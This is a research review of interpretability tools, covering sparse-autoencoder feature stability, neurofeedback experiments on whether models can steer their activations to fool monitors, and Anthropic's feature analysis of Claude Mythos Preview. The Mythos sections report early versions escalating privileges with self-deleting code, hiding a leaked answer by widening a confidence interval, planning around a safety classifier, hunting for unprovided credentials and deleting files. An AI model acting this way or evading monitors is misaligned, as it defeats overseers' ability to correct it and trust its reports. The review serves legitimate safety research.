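When trained on 5 million tokens, the Gemma BatchTopK SAE shared only 2.2% of its features with the reference, although it reconstructed activations nearly as well. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that a new dictionary contains the old features. Matching in both pairings is also weak evidence that two features are the same. In one such match, a feature from an SAE trained on 5 million tokens was labeled as being about medical topics, particularly cancer, while its partner in the reference was labeled as being about mathematical expressions and code.

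Agreement might be lower still for SAEs trained independently. Ghosh and colleagues list three example pairs, and in two of them both features have the same index in their dictionaries. That would be very unlikely by chance, so the SAEs probably started from the same random weights.

A feature that fails to reappear in another SAE training run may still reflect something real in the model. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compared 96 SAEs for GPT-2 and found that about 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space across runs, but each SAE divided that region differently. A high label score doesn't show that a feature is stable, because SAEs trained on a version of GPT-2 with random weights also produced high-scoring labels.

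Suppose, then, that a developer retrains an SAE after fine-tuning and finds no match for the old "concealment" feature. How much this says about the model depends on how often the feature would have disappeared anyway:

$$\frac{P(\text{no match} \mid \text{encoding changed})}{P(\text{no match} \mid \text{encoding unchanged})} \le \frac{1}{P(\text{no match} \mid \text{encoding unchanged})}$$

For a typical feature of the Llama SAEs, the probability on the right is about 0.7, so the ratio is at most 1.4. If the developer initially saw a 10% chance that the encoding had changed, the missing feature raises that to at most 14%. For a feature that normally reappears in 95% of runs, the ratio can be as high as 20, which could raise the same 10% to 69%. Developers would therefore learn much more from a missing feature if they had first trained several SAEs on the original model and recorded which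 features reappeared.

Researchers can also avoid matching features altogether. Sinha and colleagues read their trained models with the original model's SAE, which keeps the old labels, though these may no longer fit if the features have drifted. One training method, ORPO, greatly reduced the activity of the feature they followed in Llama. But the model's average score on a conversation benchmark also fell from 6.33 to 2.12, so general damage could explain the change. They also trained crosscoders, which learn one dictionary from the activations of both models and give each feature a separate direction in each model. The angle between the two directions shows how much the feature's direction has changed. However, training a crosscoder to use few features can make a feature look exclusive to one model when it isn't.

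The most direct check for any of these dictionaries is to run labelled examples of the concept through the changed model and see which features separate them. These examples are easy to find for toxicity but scarce for hidden intentions.

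## Experiments on whether models can change their own activations

Wehner and Fritz trained their models, which changed the weights. A model with fixed weights can still have different activations for the same sentence, because activations also depend on the earlier text, including any instructions. If a model could control its activations this way, a label could become misleading within a single conversation, and developers would have no changed model to compare with the original. Several groups tested this between May 2025 and October 2026. They found that most models can strengthen a concept in their activations when a prompt names it, but have little or no control over a score whose meaning they have to work out.

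### Feedback from a model's own activations

In neurofeedback, a person sees a display driven by their own brain activity and tries to change the display, for example by making a circle larger. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025; some later papers cite the first author as Li) adapted the technique to language models in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*. They ran sentences about moral and immoral behaviour through a model and averaged the activations over each sentence. They labelled each sentence 0 or 1 according to where its average lay along a chosen direction. The model then read up to 256 labelled sentences, followed by an instruction to imitate one of the two labels.

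In the "explicit" version of the task, the model wrote a new sentence. In the "implicit" version, the researchers inserted a randomly chosen sentence as the model's reply, so the model could not affect the reading through its choice of words. They measured control with Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{\bar{y}_1 - \bar{y}_0}{s}$$

Here $\bar{y}_1$ and $\bar{y}_0$ are the average readings when the model imitates label 1 and label 0, and $s$ is the average standard deviation of the two sets of readings.

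Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models shifted their readings in both versions, but much less in the implicit one. Control was strongest along the direction of a morality probe and weaker along directions that account for little of the variation in the activations. It was generally stronger in deeper layers and larger models. When writing freely, Llama 3.1 70B could sometimes push its readings beyond their usual range. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can control a small part of their activation space, and advise developers to build monitors on directions that models control less well.

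### The objection from privileged access

A model can do the explicit task without any knowledge of its activations. If the sentences labelled 1 describe kindness and those labelled 0 describe cruelty, the model can guess that a new sentence about kindness will get label 1. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, call this the trivial mechanism. They say a model has strict privileged access to a quantity if it can obtain the quantity from its internal states but an observer who sees only its input and output cannot reliably work it out.

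They illustrate the difference with a model that seemed able to report its own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. A later study found that the reports followed the style of the text the model had written. After writing a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was, and another model could guess the temperature just as well from the same text.

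The implicit task may not avoid the problem, even though the model doesn't choose the sentence. Aoki and colleagues point out that the model has read the same examples and may be planning to write something moral, so its activations on the inserted sentence could reflect that plan. Lindsey (2026) raises a similar concern in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* and acknowledges that it also applies to his experiment on thinking about a named word.

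The objection offers limited reassurance about monitors, because a plan that changes the reading without changing the text changes the monitor's score whether or not the model has privileged access. Access matters more when nobody tells the model what the monitor measures, because the model would then have to find out from its own activations or from the scores.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested the objection on another of Ji-An and colleagues' tasks, in which the model predicts the labels of new sentences. They shuffled the morality labels before training the probe. The probe still assigned every sentence a label based on the activations, but these labels were unrelated to morality. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from well above chance to about what it would achieve by always giving the more common label.

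For labels based on the directions in which activations vary most, Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on the input embeddings, which represent the words before the first layer processes them. These classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. Neither test involved control, but Singh and colleagues argue that the control results are equally consistent with a model that controls only what it writes. That explanation fits the explicit task better than the implicit one, where the planning explanation is needed.

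Singh and colleagues also questioned whether models can tell when someone has altered their activations. Lindsey had added the direction for a concept to the activations of Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength, with almost no false alarms. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they used the prompt to push the model towards a concept, without altering its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injection in this condition too. Neither model could reliably tell the two cases apart when it could also answer that the prompt had been manipulated. The models may therefore be detecting that something is unusual, rather than that their activations have changed. Singh and colleagues could not run this control on Lindsey's Claude models, so their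 results weaken his interpretation but do not refute it.

### A fixed sentence and an undisclosed rule

Aoki and colleagues designed a stricter test of control. They removed the labelled examples, told the model to repeat one sentence on every turn, and asked it to maximize a score without explaining what the score measured. A probe used the activations on the sentence to estimate a probability $p$, such as the probability that the sentence was positive in tone. The score was $100p$, rounded down, in one condition, 100 minus that number in another, and random in a third.

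A reading of 0.6 earns 60 points in the first condition and 40 in the second. A model that can control the reading should raise it in the first condition and lower it in the second, while writing the same sentence in both.

The experiment covered two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen3 models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The probes detected sentiment, morality or truthfulness, each with its own dataset of about 250 fixed sentences, and each session lasted 50 turns. Aoki and colleagues took readings at five depths and also asked the models to classify the sentence themselves, which gave 120 tests:

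$$3 \text{ datasets} \times 4 \text{ models} \times 5 \text{ depths} \times 2 \text{ measures} = 120$$

In 45 of the tests, the final result was significantly higher when the score rewarded a higher reading. The effects were inconsistent, with 24 of 40 tests significant for sentiment but only 8 of 40 for truthfulness. Qwen3-8B accounted for 19 of the 45. All the effects were small, with a Cohen's $d$ below 0.5 for the probe readings. In the sentiment sessions, the readings at the middle layer rose in all three conditions, so much of the change did not depend on the goal.

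Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models showed no reliable control. But 45 significant results are far more than expected by chance, even though the tests are not independent, so the feedback probably had some effect. The scores themselves may have affected how the models represented sentiment. If the reading starts above 0.5, the model receives high scores in the first condition and low ones in the second. It might represent a conversation full of good scores as more positive, which would raise the sentiment reading in the first condition even if the model had no control over its activations. The random condition can't rule this out, because its scores average about 50.

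### Comparing a model with an outside writer

Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, set out three hypotheses for why a reading might move in the requested direction:

- **Learning from scores:** the model works out from the conversation which sentences score well. This requires no access to its activations.
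- **Inside access:** the model chooses its sentences using information about its own activations.
- **Changed processing:** the model alters how it processes a sentence, regardless of who wrote it.

Their first experiment tested whether models have inside access to their own activations. It separated two roles, a writer that produces sentences and a subject that processes each sentence in the context of the whole conversation. The subject's activations determine a score, which the writer sees. When the two are different models, the writer has no access to the subject's activations. If inside access helps, a model should move its own readings further than an equally skilled outside writer can.

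Baldelli and colleagues used 42 measurements of activations, which they call readouts. Most have no obvious meaning, because a writer could easily guess what raises a sentiment score. Six are probes for sentiment, morality or truthfulness. Twelve use random directions chosen from outside the 20 or so along which activations vary most. Another twelve use directions in the part of the activations that a separate text encoder could not predict from the sentence. The last twelve measure how the activations change from one token to the next, for example how sharply they turn. Baldelli and colleagues rescaled every readout so that the median reference sentence scored 50 and the 1st and 99th percentiles were 100 points apart.

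The writer had 20 turns to make the score as high or as low as possible. Five models played both roles in every combination, and each session had a matching control session with random scores, for a total of 168,000 sessions. Baldelli and colleagues then used the pairs of different models to estimate what each model should achieve on itself:

$$\text{effect of writer } W \text{ on subject } S \approx m + a_W + b_S$$

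Here $m$ is the average effect, $a_W$ is the writer's skill relative to the average, and $b_S$ is how easily the subject's readings move relative to the average. Suppose the average effect is 5 points, and a model scores 8 points above average as a writer and 2 points above average as a subject. Its predicted effect on itself is 5 + 8 + 2 = 15 points. If the actual effect were 20 points, inside access might explain the other 5.

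By the last turn, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own readings by 24 points in the requested direction, and Qwen3.5-27B by 11. The other three models had moved theirs by at most one point. However, Gemma and Qwen moved the other models' readings by similar amounts, and no model did significantly better on itself than predicted, so there was no evidence of inside access.

Changed processing can't account for the whole effect either. Two of the weak writers, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and OLMo-3.1-32B, failed to move the readings of any subject. If Gemma and Qwen had changed how they processed sentences, their readings should have moved with these writers too. Learning from scores must therefore explain at least part of the effect. Choosing an obscure direction doesn't guarantee that a task requires privileged access, because a capable writer can still discover which sentences move the reading.

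### The same sentence under opposite instructions

The second experiment kept the sentence constant to test whether the model's processing changed. Baldelli and colleagues inserted the sentence as the model's reply on each of 30 turns. This avoided the copying errors in Aoki and colleagues' version, where the models had to reproduce the sentence themselves and did so correctly only 93.7% of the time on average. Baldelli and colleagues tested ten models on 40 sentences, with all 42 readouts.

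Readings can change as a conversation gets longer, even if the feedback is meaningless. The control effect therefore compares the real sessions with those that show random scores. For the goal $o$, which is either to maximize or to minimize, the effect at turn $t$ is

$$E_t^{o} = \text{average over all } r \text{ and } i \text{ of } \big( u_t(r,i) - v_t(r,i) \big)$$

where $u_t(r,i)$ is the value of readout $r$ on sentence $i$ in the real session, and $v_t(r,i)$ is its average value in the matching control sessions. Real scores may still affect the model differently from random ones whatever the goal. The main measure, called the objective difference, removes any such effect that is the same for both goals:

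$$D_t = E_t^{\max} - E_t^{\min}$$

Suppose real feedback raises the readings by 3 points when the model tries to maximize the score and by 2 points when it tries to minimize it. Only the 1-point difference depends on the goal, so $D_t = 1$.

After 30 turns, Qwen3.5-27B had the largest objective difference, at 1.8 points. Qwen3.6-27B reached 1.1 points and Gemma-4-31B only 0.4, while the other seven models were all within 0.2 points of zero. The two Qwen models showed the effect within a few turns, whether or not the prompt explained how the score worked. Gemma showed it only in the last turns, and at turn 30 only when the prompt included the explanation. In the Qwen models, most of the movement was about two thirds of the way through the network.

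These effects are statistically significant but very small. If the readouts were normally distributed, 100 points would span about 4.65 standard deviations, so the largest effect would be

$$\frac{1.8}{100 / 4.65} \approx 0.08$$

standard deviations. That is the gap between trying to raise the score and trying to lower it. The 24 points that Gemma achieved by writing freely were a shift in one direction alone. Baldelli and colleagues add that they can't exclude the possibility that random scores affect a model differently under the two goals, and so they trust only effects that persist over many turns and many readouts.

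### Scores from safety monitors

Baldelli and colleagues then replaced the 42 readouts with six activation monitors, probes for falsehood, deception, negative sentiment, negative emotion, immoral actions and formal style. The probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.71 to 0.97 on data from a different source than their training data, and were lowest for deception. Eight models tried over 20 turns to raise or lower the monitors' scores on the fixed sentences, which already scored 40 or more out of 100.

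On average across the six monitors, no model lowered the score as instructed. Only Qwen3.5-27B had a positive objective difference, of about one point, and only when the prompt did not explain the score. Even then, the score rose under both goals, but more when the goal was to maximize it.

In three other models, the difference was negative, by up to one point. This was mostly because the score rose when the prompt named the monitored concept and asked the model to keep the score low. Naming the concept may have made the model represent it more strongly.

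Letting the models reason before each sentence did not produce lasting control. Qwen3.5-27B achieved a difference of up to 5 points in turns 2 to 5, but the difference was negative from turn 7 on. When the prompt did not explain the score, the model did keep a positive difference, but only on the truthfulness monitor. One such result among six monitors and eight models is weak evidence.

Drift was a much larger problem for the monitors than deliberate control. Over a session, scores on an unchanged sentence moved by tens of points, whether the feedback was real or random. Baldelli and colleagues link this drift to the poor transfer of such probes beyond their training data. A change that large could easily move a sentence's score across a fixed threshold, so a drop in a deception score during a long conversation would give a developer little reason to suspect deliberate control.

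### Thinking and not thinking about a named concept

Models do much better when the prompt names the concept. Lindsey asked Claude models to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". He measured the cosine similarity between the activations on the copied sentence and a direction for the word. All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Most still represented it more strongly than a set of unrelated words when told not to think about it.

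Promising a reward for thinking about the word had almost the same effect as telling the model to think about it. The gap was much smaller or absent when the prompt used similar words without an instruction, such as a remark that the user often thinks, or doesn't often think, about aquariums. The models were therefore responding to more than positive and negative wording.

Lindsey suggests a simple mechanism. Attention, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, may bring some trace of any word in the prompt into the copied sentence. The instruction may change how much of that trace gets through by marking the word as more or less relevant. Models probably developed this ability for deciding what to talk about, and it requires no knowledge of what a monitor reads.

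Copying from the prompt can't explain every result. According to Baldelli and colleagues, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found that a model told to silently count the characters in each line of a passage represented the correct number in its activations. The prompt did not contain that number, so the model had to compute it.

Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, repeated the copying task on 25 open models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. They used 50 sentences and ten harmless concepts such as bread, and compared each instruction with the same prompt without one:

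$$d' = \frac{\text{mean reading with the instruction} - \text{mean reading without it}}{\text{standard deviation of the readings without it}}$$

In most models, an instruction to think about the concept raised the reading by more than 7 standard deviations at the best layer. When asked for a particular intensity from 1 to 4, most models also produced higher readings for higher numbers. They could concentrate the concept in a requested part of the sentence, most reliably at the end, but none could confine it to a requested layer.

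Larger models were not generally better at controlling their activations. Kowalski and colleagues combined six measures into one score. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest, and some of the newest models were near the bottom. The researchers suggest that reasoning training may have reduced this kind of control or moved it into forms that their measures miss. In two Olmo models with saved copies from earlier in training, the score rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early on to about 0.4 at the end. As far as the researchers know, nobody had trained the models to control their activations.

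### How far suppression went

Baldelli and colleagues describe Kowalski and colleagues' suppression results in two ways. In one passage, they write that models told not to think about a concept weaken it until probes miss it in most trials. In another, they write that the models only return the concept to the level it has when nobody mentions it. The figures support both descriptions, because the concept is weak compared with trials in which the model is told to think about it, but not compared with ordinary text.

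Kowalski and colleagues reverse the sign of $d'$ for suppression, so a positive value means the reading fell below its baseline, the level without an instruction. At each model's best layer, nearly all the values were between −0.35 and 0.56. Only Gemma 4 31B's reading fell clearly below baseline, with a value of 1.45. Choosing the best layer somewhat inflates these values. When models are told not to think about a concept, the reading therefore mostly returns to baseline and seldom falls below it.

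As a result, activation monitors caught most trials in which models followed an instruction to think about a concept and missed most trials in which they followed an instruction not to. A working monitor would be expected to miss the latter if the concept really is absent, and a threshold that rarely flags ordinary text will also rarely flag a concept at its ordinary level. Copying a sentence about a crowded bus doesn't require thinking about bread, so a model that stops representing bread isn't hiding anything. An experiment would show obfuscation only if the task depended on the concept and the model kept performing the task while the monitor's reading for that concept fell.

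The return to the ordinary level also depends on how one measures it. Kowalski and colleagues used the projection of an activation $r$ onto the concept's direction $c$, which depends on length as well as angle:

$$p = \lVert r \rVert \cos(r, c)$$

Suppose the activation has length 100 and a cosine of 0.02 with the concept's vector when there is no instruction, and length 80 and a cosine of 0.025 when the model is told not to think about the concept. The projection is 2 in both cases, although the second activation points more towards the concept. Something like this happened in the later layers of Gemma 3 27B, where the cosine stayed above its ordinary level but the activations became shorter. This may partly explain why Lindsey, who measured only the cosine, found that most Claude models stayed above baseline. He also used a different baseline, taken from unrelated words rather than from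 a prompt without an instruction.

Other traces may remain outside the chosen direction. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), a suppressed concept was harder to recover from the activations than one the prompt simply mentioned, but much easier to recover than an absent one. A reader commenting on *measuring activation control in llms*, a forum summary of Kowalski and colleagues' work, suggested that a model told to avoid bread still has to represent what to avoid, and may store "avoid bread" along a different direction from "the topic is bread". Someone replying on behalf of the study accepted that this was possible but argued that representing the instruction this way fits the spirit of what the benchmark measures. If the commenter is right, a feature labelled "bread" could be inactive while the model still holds information about bread.

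### From probe scores to intention labels

None of these experiments tested SAE feature labels, though Ji-An and colleagues mention SAE features as a target for future work. A model that could control its activations along a feature's direction could in principle switch the feature on or off, but a shift of 0.08 standard deviations would do this only if the activation was already close to the feature's threshold. Strengthening a named concept shifts readings much more, so it could more easily activate a feature whose label has little to do with what the model is doing.

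The concepts were also simpler than those in intention labels. Kowalski and colleagues point out that deception or awareness of being tested may be spread more widely across the activations than the concept of bread, and may therefore be harder to control. Baldelli and colleagues included a deception monitor, but their models had only 9 to 32 billion parameters, and they don't rule out that larger models would do better. Of these studies, only Lindsey's used a leading laboratory's commercial models, the Claude models, and he did not give them feedback from a monitor.

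None of the models had been given a hidden goal. The prompts openly asked them to change their activations, so anyone reading the conversation would notice the request. The results don't show how much such control would help a model scheme.

The two most recent groups disagree about whether their results are likely to be overestimates or underestimates. Baldelli and colleagues regard neurofeedback as a way to estimate an upper limit on the threat, because a real monitor would not show a model its score after every reply. Kowalski and colleagues regard their results as lower limits, because they did not train the models for the task or search for better prompts. Both views are reasonable, since frequent feedback makes the task easier than in deployment, but 20 or 30 turns give a model far less practice than a training run would.

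## Concealment and manipulation labels in Claude Mythos Preview

In the activation-control experiments, the researchers knew the models' goals because they had set them. A developer who wants to know what a model intends has to read labels on transcripts where the motive is unknown. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes how Anthropic does this. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners because it could find and exploit serious software flaws. The analyses of its activations used various early versions, so the behaviours they describe may not be typical of the final version.

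### Choosing features and screening transcripts

Anthropic trained an SAE on activations from about two thirds of the way through the network, using a version of the model saved during post-training. An automated pipeline then built pairs of texts that differed in a chosen concept, and used them to find the matching features. The concepts included deception, reward hacking, unsafe behaviour, evaluation awareness and distress. Researchers added other features they had noticed while reading individual transcripts.

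DeLeeuw and colleagues searched feature labels for keywords instead, as did Cundy and Gleave. Contrasting pairs are a better starting point because they show that a feature responds to the concept, but they don't show whether it responds to the topic or to what the model is doing.

During post-training, Anthropic periodically sampled transcripts and recorded the highest strength that each feature reached in each one. Feature $i$ flagged a transcript if

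$$\max_t f_i(x_t) > q_i$$

where $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$ and $q_i$ is the feature's 99th percentile on a calibration set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. A further filter kept notable or concerning behaviour, and people read the worst cases.

Because the threshold is relative, each feature flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts even if the model never misbehaves. If there were 100 features and they flagged transcripts independently, $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%, of ordinary transcripts would have at least one flag. Anthropic doesn't give the number of features, but the later filters must remove many of the flagged transcripts, and they select for behaviour that looks concerning. The published examples are therefore cases where the label seemed to match the behaviour.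 They can't show how often a label is active when the behaviour doesn't match it, or how often it is inactive during misbehaviour, as deception labels were in open models.

In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for information about how its task would be scored, and it eventually found the grading criteria. In another, the model had to delete some files but lacked the deletion tool because of a bug, so it emptied the files instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered this workaround. The solution was valid, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as moral ones. Although the label names feelings, the transcript supports only the claim that the model may have registered a conflict with an implied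 rule.

### Labels during two cover-ups

In a few rare cases, early versions of the model broke a rule and then hid what they had done. Anthropic examined two of these cases in detail and has not seen this behaviour in the final version.

In the first case, the model lacked permission to edit some files and found a way to run code with privileges it was not supposed to have. It designed the code to remove itself afterwards and wrote in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. Features for strategic manipulation were active during the cleanup, and a feature for concealed or deceptive actions was active while the model wrote the line that triggered the code.

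Anthropic accepts that the reason given in the comment is technically plausible. The feature labels support the less innocent reading, but the model had already called its plan "sneaky", and that word alone may have activated features for underhand behaviour.

In the second case, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search query that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted the answer without mentioning the leak, and it widened the confidence interval so that the result would not look suspiciously exact.

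No concerning feature was active when the model wrote the query, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the leak was an accident. Features for cheating and for having privileged information became active once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation became active when the model chose the interval.

A change like this within one task is better evidence than a single active label, because the subject matter stayed much the same. But the model reasoned in writing about how precise its answer could look, so a person reading the transcript would have noticed the cover-up without using the features. Those written words could also have activated the features. The features' inactivity during the query is evidence of an accident only if the same features would have been active during a deliberate search, which Anthropic did not test.

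In a third episode, a safety classifier stopped the model from putting a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model wrote that the classifier was right, then wrote a plan to leave a place where the user could add the setting later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active as it wrote the plan. These activations are harder to explain by wording than those in the first two episodes, because the text mentioned none of these things.

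Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe activations in words. It described the workaround as legitimate and leaving the setting to the user as the right decision. Anthropic reconciles these descriptions with the features by interpreting the features as a sign that the model was getting around a check, without implying that the model thought this was wrong. On that reading, the label "policy violation" described the act accurately but would have misled anyone who used it to judge the motive.

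### Steering and destructive actions

Anthropic used steering to find which internal directions influence destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked. Researchers cut off real coding transcripts just before the destructive step and had the model continue them with different directions added to its activations. They used an earlier version of the model in which the problem was more pronounced.

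The researchers tested SAE features whose interpretations seemed relevant, along with emotion vectors and persona vectors. Emotion vectors come from comparing activations on stories about characters who feel a given emotion. Persona vectors come from comparing samples from models prompted to act with different personalities. The last row of the table is from a separate experiment on one transcript, in which the model searched for login credentials that nobody had given it.

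| Direction | Type | Effect of amplifying it | Match with the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| "peaceful", "relaxed" | Emotion vectors | Less deliberation, more destructive actions | Poor |
| "frustration", "paranoia" | Emotion vectors | More deliberation, fewer destructive actions | Fair for paranoia, poor for frustration |
| "perfectionist", "cautious", "analytical" | Persona vectors | More deliberation, fewer destructive actions | Good |
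| "unsafe and risky code" | SAE feature | More refusals, less searching for credentials | Good only if the name means recognising a risk |

The first three rows are the groups that Anthropic lists as reliably affecting destructive actions, and none of them consists of SAE features. Anthropic doesn't report results for each SAE feature it tried, but evidently features with relevant-sounding labels didn't always have a reliable effect.

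The emotion results also held without steering. Before destructive actions, readings for positive emotions were higher, and readings for negative emotions and rigor were lower, than in similar transcripts where the model stopped to think. Anthropic suggests that positive emotion vectors push the model to act at once, while negative ones make it stop and consider the risk. This explains the result after the fact, but someone who had only the vectors' names would probably have watched for anger and treated "peaceful" as reassuring.

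Anthropic doesn't report steering the "strategic manipulation" or "avoiding suspicion" features by name, so there is no published test of what they do. The published evidence for these labels, which sound the most like scheming, is that the features were active at suspicious moments.

### The dual role of "transgressive action" features

While studying features that correlate with rule-breaking, Anthropic repeatedly found that strongly amplifying a feature made the model less likely to show the associated behavior. This happened at steering strengths well below those that garble the output. In the credentials transcript, amplifying the "unsafe and risky code" feature made the model stop, flag the task as unsafe and refuse. Suppressing the feature also reduced the search for credentials, but the model then did the task by ordinary means without ever considering a search.

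In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the misbehaviour and stronger amplification reduced it. Anthropic's explanation is that such a feature carries both the idea of the action and a negative judgement of it. One can write the chance of the action as

$$P(\text{action}) = P(\text{considers it}) \times P(\text{does not refuse} \mid \text{considers it})$$

and see how the two roles compete. In a hypothetical case, the unsteered model considers the action 60% of the time and goes ahead in 90% of those cases, so the action occurs 54% of the time. With the feature suppressed, the figures might be 10% and 100%, which gives 10%. Moderate amplification might raise the first figure to 80% and lower the second to 85%, giving 68%. Strong amplification might make the model consider the action 95% of the time but go ahead in only 10% of those cases, which gives 9.5%. A researcher who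 counted only the actions would see almost the same result from suppressing the feature and from amplifying it strongly.

As support, Anthropic reports that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the "unsafe and risky code" feature are all negative and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". Those three each have a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the feature. That may be well above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but it means each vector accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length. Vectors for emotions of this kind also point in similar directions, so the ten matches are not independent evidence. The refusals are stronger evidence for the negative judgement.

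This dual role makes the labels harder to use for both monitoring and steering. High activity in a feature for unsafe code may mean that the model is about to do something unsafe or that it is about to refuse. Suppressing the feature to make the model safer could remove the signal that leads it to refuse as well as its tendency to act unsafely.

Anthropic compared the pretrained model with the post-trained one on transcripts cut off before a misaligned action. After post-training, cheating on tasks and overeager behaviour were more common, while deception and destructive actions were modestly less common. Researchers found it hard to trace these changes to particular features, because the effect of steering a feature often changed during post-training. They also found no clear relation between a feature's causal effect and how much its activity had shifted. A label that passed a steering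 test on one saved version of the model may therefore need retesting on the next. Searching the training data for key phrases sometimes explained the behaviour more clearly than the features did.

### How an activation verbalizer learns to describe activations

An SAE label describes a feature across all the texts where it is active, whereas an activation verbalizer writes a new description for each activation. Anthropic used activation verbalizers in the Mythos Preview card before it had published the training method, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

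A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both copied from the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt with the activation inserted in place of one word, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one the activation came from, and has to reproduce the original activation from the description alone.

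For an activation $h$ and a description $z$, training tries to minimize

$$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

where $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns directly from this error. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, because it writes discrete words. It produces several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with smaller errors more likely. If two descriptions lead to errors of 0.3 and 0.5, training favours the first whether or not its sentences are true.

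Simple copies produced nonsense at first, since neither had ever had to translate between activations and descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore started both on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which had to list what a model reading the text would need to keep in mind. A penalty for moving away from this starting point helped to keep the descriptions readable. They measured quality by the share of variance explained:

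$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error}}{\text{variance of the activations}}$$

The fraction of variation captured by the descriptions was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning. Even a good verbalizer's descriptions therefore leave out 20% to 40% of the variation, which could include an intention.

The two models could have developed a code that only the reconstructor could interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

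### False statements and how researchers check them

Verbalizers make false statements about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. The errors are usually related to the text's subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. General themes were more often right than names or quotations, and a statement that recurred at several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true than one that appeared once.

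Deleting true statements from a description hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. However, deleting false statements on a related subject hurt it more than deleting unrelated ones. A false but related statement, such as one naming the wrong king of the right dynasty, may help the reconstructor find the right region of activation space, so the training signal can reward it.

These checks apply to statements about the text, which a reader can compare with the text itself, but there is no similar record for checking a statement like "the model wants to avoid detection". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes and confirming those themes with other methods.

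In one case, researchers confirmed the verbalizer's output with evidence from outside the model. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Russian appeared in the verbalizer's output long before the answer began, and before anything in the prompt clearly suggested it. The researchers suspected faulty training examples and later found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers remained in the original language.

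The researchers also edited descriptions and used the reconstructor to turn each edit into a steering direction. In one test, the model had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the verbalizer's description suggested that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". When the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, the steering succeeded about half the time, but the edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second test avoids that problem. The model had to give an odd number, but its instructions implied a reward for even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description led to more odd answers, even though the edit didn't mention odd numbers. But the model's behaviour in this toy setting was brittle, and the experiment appears not to work through Anthropic's public interface.

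Developers who train a verbalizer on an early version of a model and use it on later versions need it to keep working after the model is trained further. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually trained their verbalizers on early versions of Claude models and report that these transferred well to other versions, though they did not study this carefully.

### How often the model seemed to recognise a test

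A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic calls this evaluation awareness "verbalized" if the model mentions the test in its reasoning or answer, and "latent" if tools that read its activations suggest it. Latent awareness that the model doesn't mention is "unverbalized".

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used transcripts from automated behavioural audits, excluding those in which the scenario itself mentioned evaluation or monitoring. It ran the verbalizer at the start of each of the model's turns, and a language model judged whether the verbalizer's description indicated awareness of a test.

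- Of the turns in these audits, 7.6% showed awareness in some form, mostly unverbalized. Another 9.4% were ambiguous and 83.0% showed none.
- Of the conversation branches, meaning the separate conversations the model saw within an audit, 71.3% showed no unverbalized awareness.
- Of about 2,700 turns in 465 transcripts of internal coding work at Anthropic, seven turns, or about 0.3%, showed latent awareness, and none showed verbalized awareness.

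The first two figures are compatible because a branch can contain many turns. If each turn independently had a 7.6% chance of showing awareness, a four-turn branch would have a 27% chance of showing it at least once. Quoting only the per-turn figure would make the problem look several times smaller.

The low rate in internal work suggests that the verbalizer doesn't describe every task as a test. But ordinary coding is an easy comparison because it looks less like the audits than high-stakes work does. Anthropic notes that false signs of awareness could be more common in high-stakes work.

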